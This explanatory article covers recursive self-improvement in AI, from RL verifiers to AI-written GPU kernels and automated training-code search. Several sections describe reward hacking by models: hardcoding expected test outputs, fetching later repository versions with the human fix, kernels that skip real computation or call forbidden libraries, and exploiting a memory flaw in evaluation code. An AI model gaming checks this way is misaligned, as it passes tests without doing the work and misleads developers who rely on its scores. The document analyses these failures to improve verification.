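# Recursive self-improvement in AI: from AI-written kernels to AI-designed training environments and verifiers

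## What it takes to train a model, and which parts AI can take over

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI improving AI so that the improved system is better at making the next improvement. Nobody has built the full form, which involves no people, but AI companies already give their own models part of the work. The November 2026 *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes AI agents (models that work through many steps by themselves, running code and using tools) that write software, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

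In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would in turn design even better ones, and Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes disagreement over how AI is now used to develop AI. Some observers see the early stages of Good's loop, while others see something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

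Designing machines at an AI company involves a long series of jobs, although Good treated it as a single activity. AI is much further along with some of these jobs than with others.

### How a model is made

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and running it means repeatedly multiplying large tables of numbers on graphics processors (GPUs) or other AI chips. Training therefore starts with code for these chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on one of them. A faster kernel computes the same result in less time, which makes every training run that uses it cheaper.

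The training code sits on top of the kernels. It feeds in data, spreads the model over many chips, measures how wrong the model's output is and works out how to change each weight. It also has many settings, such as the size of each change, which engineers choose largely by trial and error.

The model then learns from text in a stage called pretraining. It predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and the training code adjusts the weights to make the true continuation slightly more likely. *Understanding AI*, an introductory guide, compares the weights to knobs that training tunes, and stresses that poor text gives poor predictions. Collecting and cleaning the text is therefore a separate job.

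A pretrained model continues text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or finish tasks. Post-training teaches it to do so. Some of this training is imitation of good examples, and a large part is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training code adjusts it towards the attempts that earned more reward. Evaluation comes next, ideally on held-out tests, meaning problems the model never saw in training. Finally, somebody looks at the results and decides what to do next, which might be to change the data, add a new kind of exercise, or drop the idea.

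Toner and colleagues divide most of this work between research engineers and research scientists. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets and simulated settings. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) makes a similar distinction and reports that the company's model Claude has advanced a long way in both engineering and research. According to the report, people no longer need to tell Claude how to reach an engineering goal, and Claude matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but a large gap remains in choosing goals. Owen and Bye (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an article for the research group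 Epoch AI. They write that AI can do software tasks, create datasets and push up a defined score, but has not shown that it can carry a research project from beginning to end. The companies' own figures suggest that AI is quickly taking on more of the work. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that 26% of its internal AI research and development was done with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

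### One step of reinforcement learning

Most of what follows depends on RL, so we will walk through one step of it on one small task. Suppose the task is to fix a program's function for counting the days between two dates, which returns one day too few whenever 29 February falls between them.

The model gets a copy of the program, an instruction, and the ability to open files, edit them and run code. Somebody has also written a few tests, each a pair of dates with the right count. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for Epoch AI in early 2026, describe this as a standard format: a code repository frozen at a moment when some tests fail, an operating system with tools, and a grader that reruns the tests afterwards. The task, the setting and the means of scoring together make up the environment. (Usage varies. Barber and Denain keep "task" and "environment" apart, while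 admitting that the boundary is fuzzy.)

The success condition is the statement of what must be true at the end. In this example, the function must return the right count for every pair of dates, and nothing else in the program may have broken. The verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt meets that condition. Here it is the program that runs the tests, which check only a handful of date pairs.

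*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating such tasks automatically, describes the training step. The model makes several attempts, $a_1, \ldots, a_G$, at the same question, and the verifier $V$ gives each a reward $r_i = V(a_i)$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training code then changes the weights to make attempts like the passing ones more likely and attempts like the failing ones less likely.

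Say the model makes eight attempts at the date function and two pass. The average reward is 0.25. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so in the simplest version the two passes get $1 - 0.25 = +0.75$ each and the six failures get $-0.25$ each. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing. This is why difficulty matters so much to people who build environments. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees considered a task worth using only if the model succeeded at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

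Suppose one of the two passing attempts never touched the leap-year logic. Instead, it checks for the exact dates in the tests and returns the expected numbers. The verifier gives it a 1, the same as the real fix, and the training code strengthens both. Earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero traces it to the use of proxies. Passing unit tests is a proxy for working code, but code can pass the tests without working. In a less contrived example, one researcher told Barber and Denain of models that look up later versions of the repository, which already contain the human fix.

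### Four jobs in every task

Every task in making a model contains four jobs: setting the goal, doing the work, writing the check and accepting the result. With the date function, somebody decided it was worth fixing, a person or an AI edited the code, somebody wrote the tests, and somebody reviews the fix and decides whether to put it into the product. Handing these jobs over to AI carries very different risks, so a description of how automated a task is should specify which of the four it means.

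When an AI writes a kernel, an engineer specifies the operation and the chip, and the AI writes candidate programs. A test runs each candidate and an older, slower, trusted version on the same inputs, then compares their outputs and speed. If a candidate is bad, its outputs differ from the trusted version's or it runs no faster, and the company has lost some computing time. The test may have flaws, but the trusted version it uses existed before the AI started.

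When the AI writes a grader instead, such as the tests for the date function, there is usually no reference to check it against, because the grader is itself the standard. If the AI forgets leap years when it writes the tests, wrong fixes pass, the average reward rises, and the training curve looks like progress. The mistake also spreads further, because every model trained on those tests picks it up. If one model writes both the fix and the tests, it may well overlook leap years in both. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls the general pattern a self-confirming loop and points out that it can arise without an adversary.

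Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the problem an exact form (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind just described). Let $p$ be the share of attempts that pass and $q$ the share of passing attempts that are in fact wrong. Training pushes up $p$. What the developer wants is $p(1-q)$, the share that are right. If $p$ rises from 40% to 60% while $q$ rises from 10% to 50%, the reward has gone up by half and correctness has fallen from 36% to 30%. Under a simplified model of training, with a fixed verifier that never rejects a right answer, Moya and colleagues show that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch exactly when, at some moment,

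$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p},$$

where the dots mark rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as passing attempts shift towards wrong ones; the right side is the correctness gained from more attempts passing. There is a feedback in it as well. Wrong passes pull on the weights in proportion to how common they already are, so a hack that gets a foothold can strengthen its own hold, unless the lessons from correct answers pull hard enough the other way.

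Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, a developer cannot tell from the training logs alone whether a verifier is passing wrong answers. Their proof compares two worlds with the same model and the same verifier. Every passing answer is right in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. The verifier gives the same ones and zeros in both, so training runs identically and leaves identical records. A monitor that has only those records, and no information about correctness beyond what the verifier provides, therefore cannot tell the two worlds apart.

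This is a worst-case result, and it allows for any passing answer being wrong. An engineer who knows the calendar and reads the code can quickly rule out most such possibilities, but she is using knowledge from outside the verifier. The paper calls this knowledge an audit, meaning the true verdict on some of the answers that passed. In the paper's experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

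Plenty of verifier errors do less harm than this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates false positives, where a wrong answer earns the reward (at rate $\rho^+$), from false negatives, where a right answer is refused it (at rate $\rho^-$). A right answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one $\rho^+$. Since the update compares attempts with each other, only the difference counts:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

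A verifier that passes 10% of wrong fixes and fails 20% of right ones gives $J = 0.7$, so the model still learns in the right direction, with a signal 70% as strong as a perfect verifier's. This holds if the verifier's error rates depend only on whether the fix is right. A wrong fix that memorises the test dates breaks this assumption because it passes every time, so the model can learn to produce such fixes.

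The distinction between scattered and exploitable mistakes may explain why *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) can argue that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. In the tasks it studies, a language model judges answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The paper compares the judge used in training with a "golden" judge, but the golden judge's agreement does not prove that an answer is correct. The paper also does not establish which errors cause which outcomes, and an overall rate of agreement could easily fail to distinguish scattered mistakes from exploitable ones.

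So an AI can write graders, provided somebody can independently check a sample of what those graders accept. The practical difficulty is the number of graders. Toner and colleagues mention an employee of a leading AI company who was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new RL environments, far more than he could have made alone. One person probably couldn't read a thousand graders closely. Anthropic reports a similar problem in ordinary programming, where human review became a new bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

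### What counts as self-improvement

The phrase "AI improving AI" covers at least three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

One is AI that helps to build AI. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development, from a coding assistant to a fully automated laboratory. The AI doesn't have to improve itself, so a model that writes a faster kernel counts even though the model itself doesn't change.

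Chen and colleagues call a system self-improving if it takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its own outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". That covers a model that rereads and corrects its draft, an agent that rewrites its own instructions and tools, and a model that trains on its own successful solutions. The gain can easily be limited to the task at hand. For example, a model that has taught itself to do more algebra problems may be no better than before at devising training methods.

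Self-improvement is recursive only if one improvement makes the next one easier. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" for how much a stronger research capability raises the productivity of later research. The paper measures this gain over a whole development system, including the people and procedures that evaluate, train and deploy successors, because part of the gain can be lost along the way and the rest arrives after a delay. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve, for example, found faster matrix-multiplication kernels, which Google used in its own AI infrastructure. Chen and colleagues call it the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development. Faster kernels make training cheaper, but the loop gains strength only if the next model is better at finding the next speed-up, which a faster kernel alone does not guarantee.

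Researchers apply the label "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) broadly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) collected 173 papers that mention the term or a close variant in the title or abstract, and kept the 114 that ran a loop, tested the result and claimed an improvement. Of these, 90 call their own system RSI. To be included, a study needed a loop that used an AI system's outputs, evaluations or experience to propose and keep changes, but it did not have to show that one round made the next easier.

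Official and journalistic definitions of RSI instead focus on the absence of people. Anthropic defines RSI as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company's timeline runs from hand-written code through chatbots and coding agents to today's autonomous agents, and ends with "closing the loop", dated "20XX?". The AI Security Institute uses the term for the full automation of AI research and development, with no need for human intervention. Scribner (2026), in the Axios explainer *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, describes it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. These definitions are similar, but Anthropic and Scribner define an ability while the Institute defines a process, so a company could have a system that meets the first two definitions and still keep people involved in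 its research.

Chen and colleagues instead distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended RSI, in which it also changes the criteria or the mechanisms by which it improves, and no fixed outside standard remains. A laboratory with no staff that trained each successor against the same human-written tests would satisfy Anthropic's definition but would still be bounded in this sense. The survey's distinction is more informative than Anthropic's definition for anyone worried about graders drifting away from what people wanted.

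The survey also sorts systems by how far the loop is closed, which comes down to who validates an improvement:

- With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change.
- With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy.
- In a closed loop the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements, and no person reviews them.

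Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study bounded self-refinement with a human on the loop. Chen and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Published research shows what happens inside the leading companies only as far as they choose to report it. Their scale also takes the objective as given, so it tracks who writes the verification check and who accepts the result, but not who sets the goal. It could therefore rate a loop as fully closed even if a person still chose the goal.

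## Writing chip code with AI

AI companies had AI write kernels early on because it is easy to check that a new kernel is correct and faster. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dr. Kernel* that these two measurements also make kernel writing well suited to reinforcement learning. Companies also had good reason to want the help. Writing fast kernels takes expert knowledge of both algorithms and hardware, and engineers often can't reuse a kernel on the next generation of chips, according to the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026).

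### Why moving data matters as much as arithmetic

A GPU keeps most of its data in a large memory, but its arithmetic units work on numbers in much smaller, faster memories beside them. A kernel has to bring the numbers across, calculate with them and send the results back. A well-written kernel moves data and calculates at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the pace. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, use this fact to work out the shortest time in which a chip could possibly carry out an operation:

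$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{F}{P},\ \frac{M}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $F$ is the number of arithmetic steps, $P$ is the most arithmetic steps the chip can do per second, $M$ is the number of bytes that have to move, and $\beta$ is the number of bytes the memory can move per second.

On a chip with $P = 10^{15}$ and $\beta = 4 \times 10^{12}$, adding two lists of a billion two-byte numbers takes a billion additions, which the arithmetic units could do in a microsecond. But the chip also has to read 4 gigabytes and write 2, which takes 1.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99.9% of the time, and making them faster wouldn't help.

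Multiplying two tables of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers is the opposite case. The arithmetic takes about 1.1 trillion steps, or 1.1 milliseconds, while reading both tables and writing the result takes only 0.1 milliseconds if the kernel reads each number from the large memory just once. But every entry in the result depends on a whole row of one table and a whole column of the other. A kernel that fetched them again for every entry would move 2.2 terabytes and take more than half a second, about 500 times as long as the arithmetic.

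Engineers avoid this by tiling, which means loading a block, or tile, of each table into the fast memory and using it for many entries before loading the next. Larger tiles require fewer reads from the large memory, but they take up more of the fast memory, so the chip can work on fewer of them at once. The best tile size depends on the chip.

Another common technique is fusion, which merges several operations into one kernel. *EGG* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of attention, the operation in which a language model compares each piece of a text with the other pieces. For a text of $N$ pieces, the straightforward method builds an $N \times N$ table of scores, writes it to the large memory, reads it back to rescale it, writes it again, and reads it once more for the last step. This adds $4N^2$ reads and writes, or 400 million for a text of 10,000 pieces. FlashAttention,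 a well-known kernel, keeps running totals and never writes the table to the large memory.

These choices interact, and Han and colleagues cite an estimate that even a small part of a neural network can have up to a billion possible configurations on a GPU. Small changes to the code can make a kernel many times faster or slower. Engineers therefore find good kernels largely by trying different versions and measuring them, and an AI can try many versions.

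### From a reference program to a faster kernel

Somebody first has to specify the operation. In the test that Yang and colleagues built at Alibaba, the AI agent gets a reference program written in PyTorch (a widely used library for AI programming), a program that generates inputs, and a list of the table sizes the kernel must handle. The agent isn't shown the speed of Alibaba's own kernel, where the operation came from, or the theoretical limit $T_{\min}$, since it could use these to look up a known answer or aim at the score directly.

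The agent then writes candidate kernels. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Baidu for a kernel-writing contest at the MLSys 2026 conference. In each round, the system's agents start from one hypothesis about what is slowing the kernel down and write a few candidates based on it.

A compiler translates each candidate into instructions for the chip. Weaker models often fail at this step. Yang and colleagues counted 683 failures across six models, and in 365 of them the code never compiled into a working program.

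If the candidate compiles, the test runs it and the reference on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The outputs rarely match exactly, because computers round their results and a kernel that adds numbers in a different order rounds them differently, so the test needs a tolerance. Yang and colleagues allow an absolute error of 0.01 and a relative error of 5%, and require a kernel to pass on five sets of random inputs. This comparison found another 257 failures, in which the kernel ran normally and returned a table of the right size with the wrong numbers.

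To time a kernel, Yang and colleagues first run it a few times to warm up. They also check that the chip's clock speed is fixed. Before each run, they empty the chip's cache, a small store of recently used data, because data left there could make the kernel look faster than it would be in normal use.

When a kernel is correct, a profiler records how the chip spent its time, such as waiting for memory. The agent reads this record, revises the code and tries again. Baidu's system tests new candidates on a few representative inputs, then runs the best one on the full set, which for one operation contained 128 workloads. The new kernel replaces the old one only if performance improves over the whole set and all outputs are correct. The system also records failed ideas so that agents don't repeat them.

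AI did only one of the four jobs here, writing the kernels. Shui and colleagues chose the objective, wrote the checks and made the final decisions about which kernels to keep. They also collected reference code for the agents to learn from and stepped in when the search got stuck.

### Searching with a fixed model

AlphaEvolve, Google's coding agent, runs a similar loop, but it improves only the program and leaves the weights of the models that write the code unchanged. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement, describes a fast Gemini model that explores many ideas working with a more powerful one that makes deeper suggestions. The models propose changes to existing programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and a database stores them. An evolutionary algorithm then picks programs from the database to put into the next prompt.

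AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. This sped up an important kernel in Gemini's architecture by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The gap between these two numbers is a case of Amdahl's law, which says how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a kernel takes up a share $s$ of the run time and becomes $k$ times faster, its share of the original time falls from $s$ to $s/k$, so the saving is

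$$s - \frac{s}{k} = s\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

A 23% speed-up means $k = 1.23$, so the kernel takes about 19% less time. For this to cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, as Google reported, the kernel's share of that time, $s$, must have been about $0.01 / 0.19$, or 5%. Even reducing the kernel's time to zero would therefore have saved only about 5%.

Some kernels matter much more than others. Yang and colleagues recorded how Alibaba's chips spent their time when serving models to users, and found that one attention operation accounted for 36% of the time spent on the 30 operations in their test. Speeding up that operation by 23% would save almost 7% of the total. A second 23% speed-up would save less, because the operation would by then take up only about 31% of the remaining time. Compounding the gains from faster kernels would therefore require continually finding new parts of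 the system to speed up.

The 1% was still worthwhile because training a model like Gemini takes a huge amount of computing. Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve cut the engineering time for optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Amdahl's law doesn't cover this gain, which could matter more than the 1% if it lets engineers optimise kernels they never had time for. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) note in the accompanying paper, *AlphaEvolve*, that the system sped up the training of the model it runs on, although cheaper training alone doesn't strengthen the loop.

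### Training a model to write kernels

Reinforcement learning puts the improvement into the model instead. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights to write kernels in Triton, a language based on Python that is easier to use than CUDA, the standard language for Nvidia's chips. They began by having GPT-5 write kernels for about 8,000 tasks, with five rounds of feedback on each, and trained their model to imitate the results. In the RL stage, the model revised its own kernels over several turns, and each version earned the reward

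$$R = C + C \cdot \min\left(\frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},\ 3\right),$$

where $C$ is 1 if the kernel is correct and 0 if it isn't. A wrong kernel earns nothing, a correct one that only matches the reference's speed earns 2, and a correct one that is three times faster earns 4. The cap at 3 stops a freak timing result from producing an enormous reward. Each turn also gets credit for the rewards of later turns, so a mediocre draft that leads to a good kernel still counts for something.

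Liu and colleagues also changed GRPO, which scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own. They did so because that average includes the attempt itself. Suppose only one of four attempts is correct, earning a reward of 2 while the others earn 0. The average is 0.5, so GRPO gives the correct attempt a score of 1.5. Liu and colleagues subtract the average of the other three instead, which is 0, so the score is 2. This makes each success count for more on hard tasks, where correct kernels are rare.

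AlphaEvolve's method needs no training and can use the strongest model available. RL requires training up front, but the trained model can write kernels for operations it has never seen. Yu and colleagues describe a larger RL system, CUDA Agent, which trains in a full programming environment with automatic tests and profiling. They report that on the easiest level of KernelBench, the field's standard benchmark, its kernels run faster than PyTorch's ordinary execution 99% of the time.

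### What KernelBench measures

KernelBench has 250 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each task provides a PyTorch program, and the model must write something that gives the same outputs in less time. *KForge* (2026), a paper on writing kernels for several makes of chip, describes its main measure, $\text{fast}_p$, as a combination of correctness and speed. It is the share of all $N$ tasks for which the kernel is correct and at least $p$ times as fast as the baseline:

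$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{i : \text{kernel } i \text{ is correct and } \frac{T_{\text{baseline},i}}{T_{\text{kernel},i}} \ge p\right\}.$$

Suppose a model writes ten kernels. Four are wrong and count as failures however fast they run. Of the six correct kernels, one is slower than the baseline, three are 5% faster, and two are 50% faster. Then $\text{fast}_1$ is 50%, but $\text{fast}_{1.2}$ is only 20%.

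The model trained by Liu and colleagues reached a $\text{fast}_{1.2}$ of 31.6% on the second level, against 26.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 28.6% for GPT-5. Its score rose to 47.8% when they let it keep revising and picked the best version of each kernel. This kind of selection is easy when timing the versions is enough to find the best one.

Results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. PyTorch normally runs one operation after another, but it also has a compiler, torch.compile, which fuses and tunes operations without a language model. Han and colleagues compared this compiler with several AI systems. The table gives the share of tasks on which each method was correct and at least as fast as ordinary PyTorch, with the average speed-up in brackets.

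| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| torch.compile | 72% (1.09×) | 84% (1.38×) | 92% (1.36×) |
| ChatGPT 5.1, unaided | 18% (0.90×) | 32% (1.13×) | 24% (0.91×) |
| CudaForge, a system of agents | 56% (1.43×) | 90% (2.00×) | 72% (1.30×) |
| EGG, the system from Han and colleagues | 72% (1.83×) | 100% (2.73×) | 94% (1.52×) |

EGG beats ordinary PyTorch on 72% of the first-level tasks, but the compiler does too, and EGG's advantage there is in the size of the speed-ups. The table also shows how much a good procedure helps. EGG has general-purpose models work in the order an expert would, choosing the overall algorithm before tuning it for the chip. All of its kernels were correct, while ChatGPT 5.1 on its own got a third or more of the tasks wrong at every level.

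### Passing the test without a better kernel

Kernels have an unusually good verifier, but it still measures a proxy. Liu and colleagues give the example of a task that called for a kernel for a standard rescaling step. The model wrote one, which satisfied a rule that rewarded only code containing a Triton kernel, but the program never called it. The program also skipped the real computation in training mode, which was the default, so it looked very fast. AutoTriton, an earlier model trained with a rule of this kind, still produced such hacks in about 10% of cases on KernelBench's first level. Liu and colleagues now record which kernels the chip actually runs and test each program in both training and normal mode. If no Triton kernel runs in either mode, the program counts as incorrect.

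A program can also call the library it was supposed to replace. Yang and colleagues asked for kernels in FlyDSL, a language the models had hardly encountered. Some programs passed by calling PyTorch's built-in attention function or a ready-made kernel from the chip's manufacturer. To detect this, Yang and colleagues measured how much of the chip's time was spent running FlyDSL code. Kimi K2.6 was fully correct on 23 of the 30 operations, but FlyDSL code took up most of the chip's time on only 10. Whether this is cheating depends on what the developer wanted. Calling a good library is sensible if the aim is a fast product, but it doesn't show that the model can write kernels, and it won't help on a new chip that has no such library yet.

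Some kernels don't cheat but still achieve little. Liu and colleagues describe one that replaced a trivial sum and left all the time-consuming operations to PyTorch. They call this lazy optimisation, and it shows up in the gap between AutoTriton's scores on KernelBench's second level, which were 30.6% on $\text{fast}_1$ and 9.2% on the stricter $\text{fast}_{1.2}$. The reward formula helps to explain why training leads to such kernels. A correct kernel with no speed-up already earns 2, and making it 20% faster adds only 0.2, while a mistake in the attempt forfeits the whole reward. Liu and colleagues therefore added the profiler's results to the reward, so that the model gains more from working on the parts of the program that take the most time.

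The test code can also be flawed. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used evolutionary search to write kernels, and reported that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations. Outside programmers reran the kernels and couldn't reproduce some of the results. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had, in a number of cases, avoided the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation code. The search selected kernels by score, so it kept those that scored well because of the flaw.

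Timers have a similar weakness. A GPU works separately from the program that gives it instructions. If the timer stops as soon as the program hands over the work, a slow kernel looks almost instant, so the test has to wait for the GPU to finish. If the test inputs are fixed, a program could store the answers in advance. Fresh random inputs prevent this. Running each kernel in a separate process makes it harder for one to interfere with another's test or reuse leftover results.

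The theoretical limit $T_{\min}$ is a further safeguard that most kinds of programming lack. No kernel can do the required work faster than the chip can do arithmetic or move data, so when a kernel appears to beat the limit, Yang and colleagues assume that either the measurement or the calculated limit is wrong. An engineer who sees a 100-fold speed-up can calculate the limit by hand and may well find that the speed-up is impossible.

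### Kernels for real products

A kernel can pass all these checks and still be useless to a company. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels with strong benchmark scores routinely slow down once engineers put them into vLLM or SGLang, two programs for serving language models. Benchmarks mostly test one kernel on one GPU with artificial inputs. In a product, the kernel has to work with other software, and small numerical errors that seem harmless in isolation can add up over a whole model. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) says that companies also need a way to swap in a new kernel quickly and remove it if something goes wrong.

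Yang and colleagues tried to make the test more realistic. They took 30 operations from records of more than 10,000 chips serving about 20 models, and weighted each one by how much chip time it took. They then scored each kernel by $T_{\min}/T_{\text{kernel}}$, the fraction of the theoretical maximum speed it reached. GPT-5.5 did best with a weighted score of 10.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.9%, although both wrote correct kernels for more than 90% of cases.

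Even expert kernels don't reach the theoretical limit, so the 10.7% is better than it sounds. On the median operation, Opus 4.7's kernels ran at 99% of the speed of Alibaba's own but reached only about 10% of the limit, so Alibaba's kernel for a typical operation is probably far from the limit too. The weighted score is low mainly because the models did badly on the operations that take the most time. Opus 4.7 reached a median of 21% of the limit when memory was the bottleneck, but only 0.9% when arithmetic was. GPT-5.5 reached 7.4% on the arithmetic-bound operations, which is why it scored higher overall. The models had learned to avoid unnecessary data movement but were much worse at keeping the arithmetic units busy.

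These results probably understate what AI can do now. Both models are several releases old, and Yang and colleagues chose FlyDSL because the models didn't know it. But the results do show that a high rate of correct kernels is a poor guide to how much computing a company would save.

### What experts still add

For Baidu's contest system, Shui and colleagues used agents with expert help and agents working alone on the same five operations and measured the finished kernels in the same way, so the results can be compared directly. The numbers below are speed-ups over the kernels the organisers supplied. "Prompt" refers to reading a user's text and "output" to generating the reply. A Gated Delta Network is a type of layer that keeps a running summary of the text.

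| Operation | Agents with expert guidance | Agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68× | 14.54× |
| Choosing what sparse attention looks at | 18.05× | 3.81× |
| Gated Delta Network, prompt | 13.70× | 1.03× |
| Mixture of experts | 1.62× | 0.27× |
| Gated Delta Network, output | 1.12× | 0.83× |

The guided agents' kernels were faster every time, by factors of 1.35 to 13.25, and on two operations the agents working alone produced kernels slower than the ones they were supposed to improve. The very large speed-ups are partly due to slow starting kernels. On the last operation, there was little to gain because the supplied kernel was already close to the best anyone found.

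The comparison doesn't isolate the value of human expertise, because the autonomous agents also ran on different search software. The guided agents also relied mainly on GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have overtaken. The biggest gain came on the Gated Delta Network's prompt operation, where the guided system replaced the main algorithm, while the autonomous agents ended up with a kernel only 3% faster than the original. This fits the general pattern that AI does well at improving a design but less well at recognizing when to replace it, though one case can't establish that pattern.

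When progress stalled, experts stepped in to switch to another model or programming language, or to supply new reference code. But they gave much of their help in advance, as written instructions on how to profile a kernel, which references to read first and when to accept a change. The difference matters for automation because experts only have to write such instructions once, and any number of agents can then use them.

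Yang and colleagues tested something close to this second kind of help. They gave an agent 298 files of reference kernels and 244 documents on optimisation, and had it restart with a partly cleared memory whenever it got stuck. In a small controlled study, this raised one strong model's score from 28% to 42% of the theoretical limit, and its kernels overtook Alibaba's hand-tuned ones on both attention operations. At least part of the experts' advantage was therefore knowledge that the models lacked but could use once they had it.

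### Moving a model to AMD's chips in three days

One use of AI-written kernels is porting, which means getting existing software to run on a different kind of chip. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's GPUs, and moving it to other chips involves rewriting many kernels. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had done much of this work for AMD's MI355X chip in about three days. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that Claude wrote almost 100% of the kernels autonomously.

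The figure comes from a presentation to investors before Anthropic's stock market launch. IT之家's *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU，英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the presentation, says that getting models to run on a new kind of chip normally takes 6 to 12 months. The three days covered only prompt processing for one model. Generating the reply is a separate stage, in which the chip handles few pieces of text at a time and spends more of its time waiting for memory. Another Chinese report, 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), says that the port reached usable performance, so much of the tuning may remain. The time saved is large, but dividing 12 months by three days would exaggerate it.

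People did little of the work. At an AMD event, Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, described an earlier trial of the same chip. One engineer connected a rack of MI355X chips to Claude and told it to get the machine running, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*.

The result is more surprising because models usually do worse at writing code for less common chips. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* explains that leading models write fluent CUDA but make more mistakes in HIP, AMD's equivalent, because they have seen much less of it in training. They may call functions that don't exist or write plausible code that fails to compile. *JAXBench* (2026) describes the same problem with Pallas, a language for Google's AI chips, and finds that generic compiler error messages often aren't enough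 for the model to correct its mistakes.

Porting kernels has some advantages over writing them from nothing, since the version on the old chip supplies a reference for every operation and Claude could check its work at each step. AMD also publishes the source code of its compiler and most of its kernels, so an agent can read the code to find out how the chip behaves, much as Alibaba's agent drew on its library of kernels. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, believes that publishing this code puts AMD in a good position now that AI agents write so much code.

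If ports become this cheap, AI companies can buy whichever chips are available and move their models to them. Access to more computing could matter more than cutting a few per cent off each kernel's running time. IT之家 cautions that Nvidia still has a large developer community, years of software, and tools for connecting many GPUs that are closely integrated with its hardware. Moving one model's prompt processing to another chip leaves many of these advantages in place.

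## Improving training code against a fixed score

A faster kernel shortens a training run without changing what the model learns. AI agents also work on the training code, changing the layout of the network, the rule for updating the weights, and the settings. The procedure is similar to kernel search, but the score is less reliable. Two training runs with the same code end with slightly different scores because the starting weights and other details are random. An agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that look good by luck.

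### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was among OpenAI's founding employees, described an experiment with a system he called autoresearch. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the training code was only 630 lines of Python. Karpathy wrote a plain text file that told the agent what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop. The agent then repeated four steps:

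1. Edit the training file.
2. Train a small language model for five minutes.
3. Measure the model's validation loss.
4. Keep the edit if the loss fell, and otherwise go back to the previous version.

Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it didn't train on. Autoresearch uses bits per byte (BPB):

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and $B$ is the length of the whole text in bytes. Lower is better. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison even if the agent changes how the model cuts text into pieces, as the website Garry's List points out. The five-minute limit also puts different designs on an equal footing. A larger network gets through less text in five minutes, so it scores better only if it learns enough more from each piece.

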